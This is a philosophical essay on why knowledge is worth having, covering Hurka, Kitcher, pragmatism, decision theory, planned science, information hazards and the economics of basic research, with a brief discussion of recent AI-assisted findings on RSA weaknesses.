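Ross held that general principles are better to know than isolated facts, and that the more facts a principle can explain, the better it is to know. Hurka thinks Ross treated two kinds of generality as one. A truth's *intrinsic generality* is how much of the world it covers. The laws of motion apply to all objects at all times, so they have more of it than a law about bodies falling on Earth, and far more than a fact about one lawn. A truth's *relative generality* is how many other truths a person has used it to explain.

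Knowledge of a small subject can still be closely connected. On a hike north of Toronto, Hurka passed a pond that university biologists were studying. They would have known how changes in the water's temperature affected one species after another. Similarly, a historian who understands how one battle led to many later events knows a particular fact that has great relative generality.

A truth's value cannot rise in proportion to its intrinsic generality. If it did, a law that covers a billion stars would be worth a billion times as much as a fact about one of them, which Hurka finds incredible. He concludes that each extension of a truth's scope must add less value than the one before, and that the total value added must have an upper limit. He also suspects that particular facts, such as those about ancient Rome, can gain some value from being remote, because knowing them takes the mind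 beyond its own time and place.

For relative generality, he offers a deliberately simple model. Each item of knowledge is worth one unit, plus one more for every other item the person has used it to explain. The following example applies the model to three people who each know seven things. Ann knows seven unconnected facts. Ben knows how long six stones took to fall from six heights, and he has used the law of falling bodies to explain all six times. Carla has used Newton's law of gravitation to explain both the law of falling bodies and the laws of planetary motion. She has used the law of falling bodies to explain how long each of two stones took to fall, and the laws of planetary motion to explain how long each of two planets takes to go round the sun.

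| | Particular facts | Laws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 × 1 = 7 | none | 7 |
| Ben | 6 × 1 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 13 |
| Carla | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 + 3 for the narrower laws, 7 for gravitation | 17 |

Carla does best because her knowledge is the most tightly organised. The model also explains why a failed theory is not a complete loss. If Carla's belief in the law of gravitation were well supported but false, and a justified false belief were worth half as much as knowledge, that belief would be worth 3.5 units instead of 7, and her total would fall only to 13.5.

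Hurka attaches no importance to the exact numbers, but his scoring method has a problem. If Dan also knows seven truths, in a single chain where each explains all those below it, he scores 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28. This is far more than Carla's score, although his chain ends in one particular fact and her scheme explains four. He could score still higher by splitting one step of his explanation into two. The model therefore depends on how we count truths, which Treanor has shown is hard to do.

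Hurka's remedy is to sort truths into kinds, so that each further truth of the same kind adds rapidly less value, or none. In the survey of the beach, if the first grain's position were worth one unit and each further position half as much as the one before, all the positions together would be worth less than two units, however large the beach, while Ben's law alone is worth seven. But the division into kinds, which Hurka says nature does not supply, reflects a judgment that it is better to know a greater variety of truths, so his measure already includes a view about what is worth knowing.

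Apart from this, the measure is formal and ignores what a truth is about. Hurka rejects Aristotle's view that the best knowledge is knowledge of the best things. He argues that it is no better to understand the causes of pleasure than the causes of pain, and he allows that someone can have valuable understanding of car engines or the popular music of the 1960s. Such a measure might appeal to anyone who wants a machine to score how interesting a theorem is, because it does not seem to depend on taste.

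The Noperthedron is a hard case for Hurka's account. The theorem of Steininger and Yurkevich is about one solid and has so far explained little. The conjecture it refuted was about every convex polyhedron, so if that had been true, knowing it would have scored much higher on intrinsic generality. Geometers nevertheless care a great deal about the counterexample. Hurka could say that it improves their understanding of which solids have Rupert's property. But the theorem seems interesting in large part because mathematicians had been asking this particular question and expecting the opposite answer.

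### Kitcher on human interests

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that no truth is significant apart from human interests. He does not think that truth itself depends on interests. A molecule's structure is the same whatever anybody wants, but people's interests, past and present, explain why a chemist is studying that molecule and not another.

Kitcher also compares science with mapmaking, but draws a different lesson from it than Pritchard does. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, illustrates the comparison with three maps. A topographic map shows changes in height, an electoral map shows how districts voted, and a subway map distorts distances so that passengers can see where to change trains. No atlas could serve every purpose, because only the territory itself contains enough information, and the territory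 is not a map. Kitcher thinks science likewise has no single complete account of the world to aim at.

Kitcher asks what would be so valuable about achieving any proposed aim of science, whether it is finding the laws of nature, unifying the sciences or discovering basic causes. He rejects the answer that fundamental theories explain everything else. Knowing how natural selection acts on the sex ratio helps us understand trends in the numbers of boys and girls born, but a description of all the physics and chemistry involved would not.

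Counting explanations does not work either, in his view, because any truth could play a part in infinitely many of them. Hurka's relative generality avoids this objection because it counts only the explanations a person has worked out. But people work out the explanations they want, so their interests partly determine the score. Hurka answers Kitcher's question by saying that grasping general truths exercises powers of reason that other animals lack, and that a mind that knows them matches more of reality. For Hurka, there is no further answer to why that is valuable.

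Kitcher's own account traces how one question gets its significance from another. *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) illustrates this with research on syphilis. Doctors once studied how cases varied with climate and season, because a pattern might have pointed to the cause. After researchers found the bacillus that causes the disease, that question lost its significance, though its answer was still true. Kitcher draws such connections as a "significance graph", with an arrow from each question to the others that matter because of it.

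The arrows must start somewhere, some from practical aims, such as curing a disease, and others from natural curiosity about broad questions, such as what the past was like or how living things grow. A child's awe at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, doesn't come from an interest in mineral prospecting. Magnus observes that without natural curiosity as a source, every significant truth would be significant only for its uses.

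Kitcher uses this account against what he calls the myth of purity, the idea that the lack of a practical aim exempts research from moral, social and political criticism. He accepts that some researchers want only to satisfy their curiosity. But he imagines a chemist fascinated by a molecule that first drew attention through efforts to appease the public about conditions in mines, and that now interests companies for a process that damages the environment. If a little inquiry would have told the chemist this, his claim to purely intellectual aims is self-deception. Whether research counts as pure therefore depends partly on whether the researcher is *justified* in ignoring its practical connections, which is a moral question.

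Even theoretical particle physics, which may have no foreseeable use, needs a moral and political justification, because talent, time and equipment are limited and physicists who use them on one set of questions leave others unanswered. Kitcher suspects that this research is justified, but he holds that only a moral and political appraisal could show it. He is arguing against the belief that the value of knowledge normally overrides practical concerns. His argument is compatible with the more modest claim that knowledge has some final value that other goods can outweigh.

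### Well-ordered science

If significance depends on people's interests, someone has to decide whose interests count. Kitcher proposes an imaginary public debate to settle this. In Magnus's description, members of the community begin with their own preferences, learn about one another's, and accept that everyone has an equal right to pursue their aims. They try to reach a consensus out of respect for each other's preferences, according to *Science's Social Responsibility* in Issues in Science and Technology.

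They then vote on which problems and questions matter most. Experts tell them which projects might answer these questions, and give honest estimates where the prospects are uncertain. The members discuss the costs, benefits and moral objections, and vote for an agenda. When the results come in, they decide how to apply and share them.

Kitcher calls science *well-ordered* if it divides its efforts as this debate would have divided them, however the actual decisions are made. He does not propose holding the debate, which would take more time and patience than any society has.

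Magnus objects that a large part of Kitcher's account depends on natural curiosity, which Kitcher leaves unanalysed. In Kitcher's imaginary debate, a person who eats bananas but has never heard of banana blight can learn about it from farmers and see that it matters. Curiosity is less predictable. Teachers know that it can depend on how and in what order they present a subject, and even on whether the lesson comes before or after lunch. An imaginary debate doesn't specify such details, so there is no fact about which questions would have made the public curious. Magnus concludes that the ideal cannot determine, for example, how much to spend on space exploration and how much on particle physics.

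He thinks it can still expose bad arrangements, such as when medical research on mild complaints that affect a few people crowds out research on severe diseases that affect many. If he is right, well-ordered science is most useful for judging applied research and much less useful for judging the pure research whose significance is in dispute. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further, arguing that there is no reason to adopt the ideal.

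Magnus also considers a worry from the philosopher Jeremy Simon, that an informed public may miss what turns out to be important. Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity received little recognition until years after his death, and nineteenth-century deliberators would not have put them on the agenda. Magnus replies that experts could tell the deliberators that research often leads to surprises, and the deliberators might then support some projects as a gamble. He admits that this would not help them choose which projects to support.

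### Problems in place of curiosity

Brown thinks natural curiosity fails Kitcher's own test. If someone asks why it is valuable to know what the past was like, Kitcher can reply only that people with healthy curiosity want to know. Those who think science aims at the laws of nature could just as well reply that anyone who disagrees is dull.

Brown also doubts that curiosity is as widely shared as Kitcher needs it to be. Salvador Luria, a Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist, admitted he had little enthusiasm for the big problems of the universe. If the questions that drive physics excite mainly physicists, Kitcher must either count physics as less significant or let physicists decide its significance for everyone, which fits poorly with his democratic ideal. Mild curiosity would also count for very little against a pressing practical need.

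Brown's alternative comes from the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey. Peirce distinguished genuine doubt, which stops a person from continuing with something, from "paper doubt", which someone creates merely by writing down a question. A walker who comes to an unexpected fork in the path has a genuine doubt. Dewey thought the difficulty lay in the whole situation, not only in the inquirer's mind. When the usual antibiotic fails to cure a patient, something has gone wrong with the treatment, whatever the doctor feels.

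On this view, an inquiry is significant only if it addresses a genuine problem, and its significance grows with the importance of the activity the problem disrupts and the severity of the disruption. Even a small uncertainty about vaccine side effects matters a great deal, because vaccination is so important. A problem that casts doubt on the foundations of high-energy physics can be quite significant even for someone who cares little about the subject, because the disruption is so severe. The activity need not be practical in the usual sense, since composers and mathematicians also run into problems in their work.

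Brown's account fits the Noperthedron well. Geometers were stuck on a few stubborn solids, and they could not use the conjecture as a guide any further until someone settled it. The account is less helpful to anyone who doubts that the activity matters. People who count grains of sand can also get stuck, for example when the wind moves the sand, but solving their problem would be significant only if counting sand were important. To explain why geometry is more important than counting sand, Brown would need to say what makes an intellectual activity worthwhile. Kitcher looked for something close to this in curiosity, and Hurka in generality.

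### Discovered or conferred

Hurka and Kitcher would agree about most examples, and both would choose the truth about stars over the one about sand, but they disagree about why. Hurka thinks that a truth's scope and its power to explain make it worth knowing, so inquirers discover which truths are significant, and a whole society could get this wrong. Kitcher thinks that people make truths significant by caring about the questions those truths answer.

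Hurka can say that people who spend their lives counting sand and never wonder why anything happens are missing something of great value. It is harder for Kitcher to say this, because on his account a question is always significant for somebody in particular. He does say that we regard people who obsess over trifles as pathological, but the sand-counters could regard us the same way. Most readers will probably feel that the sand-counters are missing something, which favours Hurka. But these readers have the curiosity that the sand-counters lack. When we imagined that nobody in Ross's two worlds was curious, it became much less obvious that understanding made one of them better, which favours Kitcher.

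The two views can be partly combined. Perhaps a truth's generality makes it worth knowing, and human curiosity, like the conventions of chess, explains why generality counts. Kitcher would probably object that curiosity has no single object, since people are also curious about particular things such as *Tyrannosaurus*.

The disagreement matters most when the public has heard all the evidence, weighed everyone's interests fairly, and still chosen against a branch of pure research. The researchers can then say that the public has overlooked the real importance of their question only if some truths are worth knowing whether or not people care about them.

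## The view that only use counts

A public that has heard all the evidence may still vote against a branch of pure research because it thinks nobody will ever use the results. Such a vote rests on the principle that knowledge is worth having only for what people can do with it. Hedonists accept a version of this principle because they value knowledge only for the happiness it brings. Pragmatist philosophers, decision theorists and advocates of planned science have defended similar views without relying on hedonism.

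### True beliefs as guides to action

In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher William James imagined being lost and starving in the woods and finding what looks like a cow path. If he thinks of a house at the end of it and follows the path, he saves himself. The true thought is valuable because the house is. On another day he may not need the house, and then he has no use for the thought either. James knew that most of what people know is idle at any given moment. He thought we keep these "extra truths" in our memories and reference books for when one of them bears on something we have to do. A theorem about polyhedra could be one of these extra truths, and economists would then have to work out whether such a store is worth the money.

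Kvanvig points out in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* that ordinary talk about knowledge fits this picture. Parents who regret how they raised their children say "if we'd only known better." Many American servicemen posted to Nagasaki after the Second World War heard that a good daily shower would remove the danger from radiation, and they suffered for lack of knowledge.

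Socrates points out that a traveller reaches Larissa just as well with a true opinion about the road as with knowledge of it. Kvanvig thinks this tells against a purely practical account of knowledge's value, because most people prize knowledge above true opinion and usefulness does not explain why. But he also notes that someone who learns that gold is no more valuable than platinum should not conclude that gold is worthless. A pragmatist can still hold that knowledge and true opinion are both worth having for their use, and a funder who only wants useful answers need not care which she gets.

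In *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't*, auf der Straße (2013) argues that particular true beliefs are valuable when they help people succeed, but that truth as such has no value. In his example, you want to live forever and believe, correctly, that green pills make people immortal. You swallow the pills and get what you want. He argues that you succeeded because the pills work, and that nobody needs to mention truth to explain it. The word "true" is useful for talking about many statements at once, as in "everything the pope says is true", but on his view it does not name a real property that could be good or bad.

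Auf der Straße argues against Lynch, who allows for trivial truths and helpful falsehoods by saying only that it is good to believe the truth *other things being equal*. In Lynch's example of a helpful falsehood, a climber with no talent who thinks he can reach a summit is likely to get further than one who judges his chances accurately. Lynch regards such cases as exceptions. Auf der Straße replies that there are so many trivial truths that the cases in which it is not good to believe the truth may well be the normal ones.

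The climber is a weak example of a useful false belief, because he will rely on the same belief when he decides whether to turn back in bad weather. A true belief is a safer guide across all the decisions it may affect. The dispute over whether truth is a property also matters less to pure research than it seems to. Someone who agrees that truth is not a property can still value understanding why stars form, whether or not anyone acts on the answer.

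Dewey, whose idea of a genuine problem Brown borrowed, went further and denied that anyone can sort values into ends and means in the way the dispute requires. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he recalls Charles Lamb's comic essay on the origin of roast pork, in which people discover the taste when a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on build houses, put pigs in them and burn them down. The pork is as good as they think it is, but they are wrong to value it without regard to how they get it. Dewey thought that people judge any end partly by what it takes to reach it, and that once they have reached it, it helps or hinders them in whatever they do next. A theorem, for example, is an end for the mathematician trying to prove it and a tool for mathematicians who later use it.

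If Dewey is right, Moore's isolation test cannot work, because imagining a thing quite alone removes everything people use to judge its worth. A defender of pure research can accept most of this, however. Burning down a house to cook dinner is foolish even if the dinner is good in itself, and the defender claims only that knowledge has *pro tanto* value, which other considerations can outweigh. Dewey himself did not conclude that science is merely a tool. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he observed that science serves war, business and the relief of suffering, and thought it arbitrary to call any one of these its real purpose. He wanted schools to teach science as worthwhile for what it adds to a student's life.

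### What a fact is worth to a decision

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of information by how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out if she learns a fact before making it. They call this the value of information.

Suppose she has two options. Option A pays 100 if a certain state of the world holds, which has a probability of 0.3, and nothing otherwise. Option B pays 40 whatever happens. If she knows nothing more, A is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so she should take B. If she can find out first whether the state holds, she will take A when it does and B when it does not, and her expected payoff is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. Finding out is worth 58 − 40 = 18 to her, so she should pay up to that much for it.

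Now suppose that B pays 110. She will take B whatever she finds out, so she expects 110 with or without the fact. The fact is therefore worth nothing to her, though it is just as true and as hard to discover as before. On this view, learning something has value only if it could change what somebody does.

The same reasoning applies to uncertain evidence. In the earlier case where B pays 40, suppose she can use a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the state holds. The chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and a positive result raises the chance that the state holds to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. A is then worth about 63, so she switches to it. If the test is right only 60% of the time, a positive result raises the chance to about 0.39. A is then worth about 39, less than B's 40, so she stays with B.

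| What she can learn first | Expected payoff | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 |
| Result of a test that is right 60% of the time | 40 | 0 |
| Result of a test that is right 80% of the time | 48.8 | 8.8 |
| Whether the state holds | 58 | 18 |

No number in the last column is negative. In 1967 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, proved that this holds in general when information is free. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a rational person should bother to collect new evidence at all, when she could simply make the best use of what she already has. Good compared her prospects in the two cases. Write E[U(a)] for the expected utility of option a, where utility measures how much she wants each outcome, and P(e) for the chance that the evidence turns out to be e. Then:

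Deciding now: maxₐ E[U(a)]

Deciding after learning: Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e]

In the first line she picks one option based on what she knows. In the second she picks the best option for each possible result, and the sum averages over the results. If she ignored the evidence and kept her original choice, she would expect exactly the amount in the first line, because the average of her revised expectations for an option equals her present expectation for it. Choosing after each result can only match or beat this, and it does strictly better if some result that might come up would make another option better than her original choice.

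The proof assumes that getting the evidence takes no money, effort or time. Delay matters because a doctor who waits for one more test may lose the patient. The chooser must maximise expected utility, know which results are possible, recognise the one she gets, and expect to revise her probabilities by the standard rule. Learning must not change her options or their payoffs. Even then, the theorem concerns only what she can expect by her own estimates, and a misleading result can still lead her to the worse choice in a particular case.

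The condition about payoffs often fails when other people are involved. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can destroy insurance. A hundred households that dislike risk will agree to share the cost of a fire if nobody knows whose house will burn. If a perfect public forecast reveals which house it will be, the other ninety-nine have no reason to pay. Before hearing the forecast, all hundred would have preferred not to have it.

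If only use counts, the theory explains why nobody should count Wrenn's blades of grass, since no decision depends on the number. But it gives no general ranking of truths. In the early 1950s the American mathematician David Blackwell showed that one experiment is at least as useful as another to every possible decision maker only if the second amounts to a garbled version of the first. Neither of Treanor's two truths, about stars and about grains of sand, is a garbled version of the other, so which is more useful depends on who is choosing what. On this point decision theorists are closer to Kitcher than to Hurka.

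Good's theorem does not show that only use counts. Utility measures whatever a person wants, which may include knowing things. If she would give up 5 units to satisfy her curiosity about the state, learning it is worth 5 units to her even when B pays 110. Decision theory implies that useless knowledge is worthless only if the payoffs leave out such wants.

### Planning science for society

In the 1930s the question became political in Britain. At a congress on the history of science in London in 1931, the Soviet physicist Boris Hessen argued that Newton's *Principia* grew out of the practical problems of shipping, mining and war. His paper impressed J. D. Bernal, a Marxist who used X-rays to study the structure of crystals. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal argued that science would never have existed if people had wanted only to contemplate the universe, because material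 needs drove scientists to their discoveries and material instruments made those discoveries possible.

Bernal recognised that scientists aim to enjoy themselves and satisfy their curiosity, to understand the world, and to apply that understanding to human welfare. He thought the science of his day served welfare badly. Industry and the armed forces steered much of the work, researchers duplicated one another's efforts, and useful results went unused. He wanted governments to spend far more on research and to plan it to meet social needs. He also wanted the plans to leave room for fundamental work and to be flexible enough to change as discoveries came in.

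Bernal's history does not establish his conclusion. Even if practical needs gave rise to science, understanding might be worth having apart from them. Writing began largely as a way of keeping accounts, and nobody concludes that a poem is valuable only for its use in bookkeeping. His claim that unplanned science already serves somebody's purposes is stronger. If companies and armies choose most of the research questions, a public plan only changes who is in control.

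His leading opponent was the Hungarian-born chemist Michael Polanyi. On a visit to Moscow in 1935, Polanyi asked the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin about pure science. Bukharin called it a symptom of class society and said that under socialism scientists would voluntarily work on the problems of the current Five-Year Plan. Polanyi thought that science could not survive under those conditions.

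He replied in part that pure science aims at truth for its own sake, and complained that the public no longer accepted this as a reason to pay for it. He blamed this on a philosophical movement, not on changed circumstances. His examples of pure science were the proof of Fermat's theorem and the counting of the electrons in the universe, which he admitted were about as unlikely to bring a material return as any sane activity.

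The other part concerned method. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces home, most will make no progress, because few of the pieces in one share fit together. If one person directs everyone, the helpers do little more than carry out that person's ideas. They do best when they work in sight of one another and each watches for the next step that someone else's piece has made possible. Polanyi inferred that no central authority could steer science without crippling it.

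Someone who thinks only use counts can accept the argument about the jigsaw. If scientists who choose their own problems discover more, they will probably discover more that is useful, so even a government that wants only useful results should leave them alone. Bernal could answer that society has many puzzles to solve and a legitimate interest in which ones scientists finish. Events of the 1940s supported both sides. Government-directed scientists managed to mass-produce penicillin within a few years, though the work had begun with a chance observation. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed genetics in favour of the doctrines of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whom Bernal defended, and did lasting damage to Soviet biology. But Bernal's plan only required the state to choose the questions scientists worked on, and dictating the answers, as the Soviet authorities did, is much worse.

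Polanyi needs his claim about ends only if a planner could show that directed research would do more for human welfare than free research. In that case, the jigsaw analogy would no longer support his position, and he would have to say that truth is worth some loss of welfare.

### Knowledge that does harm

Anyone who values knowledge for its uses also has to count its misuses. Kvanvig notes that knowing what causes pain helps torturers, and that knowing how deadly smallpox was to native peoples helped immigrants to North America destroy them. The pragmatic theory he describes allows for this by tying the value of knowledge to what good and honest people can do with it. But a funder cannot choose who reads the results, so a realistic estimate of the research's value has to include what dishonest readers might do with them.

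The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. The hazard can come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from a general idea alone, such as the thought that nuclear fission might power a bomb. Drawing attention to something already public can also help people who would not have noticed it. None of this conflicts with Good's theorem, which concerns one person's own prospects, because an attacker may gain from a fact as the theorem predicts while everybody else loses.

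Google DeepMind's work on RSA in November 2026 is a mild example. RSA is a method of encrypting messages and signing documents, and its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on old 1024-bit keys cheaper, and that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

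Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two agents repeated a laboratory forgery of a signature in under four days, with about 3.5 times less computation than another group needed. They ran it against a software imitation of a signing device. The other finding, a more efficient way to factor many keys in bulk, is so far only a calculation. The researchers reported no attacks on live systems, and American standards have long ruled out 1024-bit keys for new signatures. Publishing is easy to defend here, because the owners of old keys have a remedy and now a stronger reason to use it.

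Less than a month later, US agencies warned of discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use, though they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They defend the research on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Both companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Their argument is strong when rivals are close to the same discovery, as two separate discoveries in recent months suggest they may be, and weaker when nobody else is looking.

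According to the statement, the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Knowledge of them is therefore as pure as the knowledge that the Noperthedron lacks Rupert's property, and a defender of final value has to say whether it was good to find them. She can answer that knowing them has some value, which the danger may outweigh. For the same reason, she can oppose research on how to make a virus deadlier, however much biologists would learn from it, and say that nobody should seek this knowledge.

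Someone who values knowledge for its own sake can also separate discovering something from publishing it. If understanding is good because of the minds that have it, a few cryptographers who understand a weakness and keep quiet about it already achieve some of that good, while every further reader adds to the danger. So harmful knowledge doesn't favor the view that only use counts. Both sides can oppose the same experiment, but they disagree about whether forgoing it loses anything besides its possible uses.

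### Where usefulness ends

Even Dewey accepted, in *Democracy and Education*, that a chain of uses must end in something good in itself. A critic who says that knowledge matters only for its use must therefore accept that at least one thing is good in itself, and has to explain why understanding is not.

A hedonist can clearly explain why knowledge isn't valuable in itself, since hedonism holds that only pleasure is. A critic who rejects hedonism might say instead that the good is whatever people want. But then understanding is good for everyone who wants it, as Steininger, Yurkevich and Murphy plainly do, and the only remaining question is how many people want it and how strongly.

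Bernal's concern for welfare suggests a list of needs, such as food, health and shelter. These are more urgent than a theory of how stars form, because nobody can enjoy a theory while starving, but that does not make them the only things worth having. People who are well fed and healthy still have to find something to do with their lives, and they spend them on friends, music, games and finding things out. A critic who accepts friendship and music as final goods but not understanding has to explain the difference. Usefulness cannot explain it, because usefulness is not what makes friendship and music final goods either.

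Auf der Straße puts the burden of proof on people who propose norms, such as Lynch's norm that it is good to believe what is true. But valuing beliefs only for the success they bring is also a norm, so its supporters have to defend it too. They might do better to accept that understanding is valuable in itself and argue, as Wrenn does about truth, that this value is very small.

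## Economic arguments for research with no planned use

Even someone who values knowledge only for its uses can accept the economic case for pure research, because that case rests on practical benefits. Economists argue that research with no planned use brings large practical benefits, and that private investors will pay for too little of it because most of the benefits go to other people. Economic data can support or undermine these claims, unlike Ross's judgment about his two worlds.

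### Why firms invest too little

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the American economist Richard Nelson reasoned that a firm will pay for research only if it expects to earn back more than it spends. Society gains from any research whose total benefits exceed what the same money and people would have produced elsewhere. The two tests would give the same result if a firm could collect all the benefits. Firms come close to this when they improve their own products, but pure research is often useful outside the firm's own business. One of Nelson's examples was Louis Pasteur, who was studying cholera in chickens when he accidentally gave some of them a weak culture. They fell ill and recovered, and a fresh culture that should have killed them later did them no harm. Pasteur changed course to find out why. A poultry company that had paid for his experiments would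 have collected only a tiny part of what vaccination has been worth.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced the problem to the nature of information. Research is risky, and firms cannot fully insure against it. Insurance that paid out whenever a project failed would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed, just as generous fire insurance encourages carelessness. A large corporation with many small projects "acts as its own insurance company", but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

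Information costs almost nothing to pass on, and one person's use of a theorem doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The most efficient price for an existing result is therefore zero, but at that price nobody earns anything by producing it.

A firm will find it difficult to charge for information, because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to be resistant to high heat. A patent might make users of the metal pay, but the discovery might also lead another inventor to test related metals. In a complete system, that inventor and everyone who benefits from the later tests would also owe the discoverer something. No real patent law goes that far. Arrow concludes that firms will invest too little in research, and that the shortfall will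 be greatest in pure research, because its results serve mainly as inputs to other research.

In this invented example, a firm can spend $10 million on either an applied project with an even chance of success or a pure one with a one-in-ten chance. Other people gain most of the benefit of the pure project unless the firm patents the result and charges for licences. The fees drive away some users, which cuts the total benefit from $200 million to $150 million.

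| Project | Chance of success | Benefit to everyone | Part the firm keeps | Firm's expected profit | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 50% | 30 | 24 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Pure, result free to all | 10% | 200 | 40 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Pure, result under licence | 10% | 150 | 120 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 15 − 10 = 5 |

The pure project with free results is best for society, but no firm will choose it. Licensing the results makes the project profitable but halves what society gains from it. Arrow thought this conflict was unavoidable in a market, because to the extent that a firm succeeds in charging for information, people will use it less than they should.

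Nelson still expected firms with many products to do some pure research, because an unexpected result would probably suit one of their products. The chemical company DuPont let Wallace Carothers study the formation of long molecules. His team noticed that a rod pulled out of one molten material drew a thread behind it, and the project led to nylon. DuPont sold to the textile, car and arms industries, which all had a use for nylon.

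In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written almost fifty years earlier but corrected three things. One was his assumption that pure scientists work with hardly any thought of application. His own research on the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley improved the physics of semiconductors in order to explain it. Another was his assumption that nobody could patent a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. Courts have since allowed patents that come very close, including one on antibodies that recognise a molecule on the surface of stem cells, which in effect gives the owner control of the molecule as a research tool. He still thinks such patents slow science down, because they let the owner decide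 who may work on the next step.

His third correction is to how he and Arrow had treated risk. They had assumed that researchers could list the possible results and attach a probability to each, as Good's theorem about the value of information also requires. Nelson came to think that researchers often do not imagine the path that events take. If he is right, no funder can calculate the expected gain from a pure project as in the table.

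The argument shows that markets underfund research, but it leaves open whether a government would fund it well. Arrow saw that a government would have to decide how much to spend and how to keep researchers efficient. He thought the best it could hope to do in setting the amount was to estimate future returns from past ones.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

The political version of the argument is older than the economic one. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the war, made the case to the president in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the US National Science Foundation; NSF, 2023). Bush called basic research "scientific capital", the fund from which all practical applications draw. He thought it statistically certain that some basic projects would lead to highly useful discoveries, though nobody could predict the results of any particular one. He wrote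 that industry would readily apply new knowledge but would neglect work that was "essentially noncommercial in nature". Between 1930 and 1940, annual research spending by industry and government had grown from about $140 million to $309 million, almost all of it applied, while spending by universities had grown only from $20 million to $31 million. Bush asked for $10 million a year at first, rising to about $50 million.

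Abraham Flexner, the educator who founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, collected stories to the same effect. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), he recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio. Flexner replied that Marconi's share was practically negligible, and that he was "inevitable" once James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887 and 1888. Neither Maxwell nor Hertz had a practical use in mind.

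Flexner portrayed the scientists he admired as less concerned with practical uses than they were. Maxwell helped set the standards of electrical resistance that telegraph engineers needed, and in the preface to his treatise on electricity and magnetism he acknowledged that telegraphy had given accurate electrical measurement a commercial value. His case looks more like Nelson's account of the transistor, in which practice and theory prompted each other, than like research driven by curiosity alone.

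Number theory, the study of whole numbers, is a better example. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that none of his discoveries had made, or was likely to make, any difference to the world's comfort, and that nobody had yet found a military use for number theory. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used it to build the RSA code. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same method in 1973 and kept it secret.

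A small example shows how directly the code depends on old mathematics. The receiver chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the message 4, someone raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and recovers the message as the remainder, 4. This works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. It implies that the remainders repeat with a period of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so raising a number to the power 3 × 7 = 21 brings it back. To find the secret number 7, an eavesdropper would need to know the 20, and therefore the two primes. Those are easy to find from 33, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

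Hardy also underestimated the usefulness of his own work, since the result in his short 1908 note on heredity became a basic law of population genetics. However, RSA needs Euler's theorem and efficient ways to find large primes, not the deep results that made Hardy famous. The example shows that a subject that looked useless in 1940 turned out to be useful, but it doesn't show that any particular theorem will be.

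The usual objection to such stories is that they include only the successes. Estimating the financial return on pure mathematics would also require counting the theorems that nobody has ever used, which Flexner and Bush did not do. Flexner agreed that freeing researchers from any thought of use would waste some "precious dollars", and he denied that later uses are the justification for pure research. He and Hardy both thought it worth doing for its own sake, so it is awkward to cite them in support of an instrumental argument.

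Delay weakens the example further. At 3% interest, a pound invested in 1763 would have grown to about £560 by 1977, so a benefit in 1977 had to be worth 560 times the original cost to justify the wait. Work done in Hardy's last years had to return only about three times its cost. Cryptographers who needed Euler's theorem might also have proved it themselves in the 1970s. A defender can answer that they probably would not have known to look for it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were searching for an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and number theory already had one.

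### Tracing inventions back to research

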